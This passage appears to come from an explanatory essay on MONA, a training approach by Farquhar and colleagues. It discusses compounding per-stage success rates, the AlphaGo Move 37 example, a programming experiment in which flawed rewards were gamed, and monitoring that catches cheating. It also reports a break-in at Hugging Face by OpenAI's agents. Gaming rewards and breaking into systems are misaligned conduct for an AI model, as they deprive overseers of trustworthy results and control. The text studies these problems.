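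Settling for an adequate result at each stage also lowers the chance of completing a long task. If a system settles for a 95% chance of success at each of ten necessary stages, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time, and with 100 stages the figure is 0.6%. A 95% chance of completing all 100 stages requires about a 99.95% chance at each one. Yudkowsky wanted every subtask to stop at an adequate result, but an adequate result on a long task may require a nearly optimal result on each subtask.

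MONA agents miss out on plans whose merit an overseer can't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not have learned the move, because the overseer would have disapproved. Such an agent could still surpass people at many tasks, since judging a proposed step is easier than thinking of one. When the reward is flawed, the loss is also smaller than the measured reward suggests. In the programming experiment, the agent with the lower measured reward wrote better code.

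In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against training current systems this way, because the risks were still limited and monitoring could catch most cheating. They suggested exceptions where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has since strengthened the case for such exceptions. Developers who make them would still need an approval signal that works outside a toy grid.
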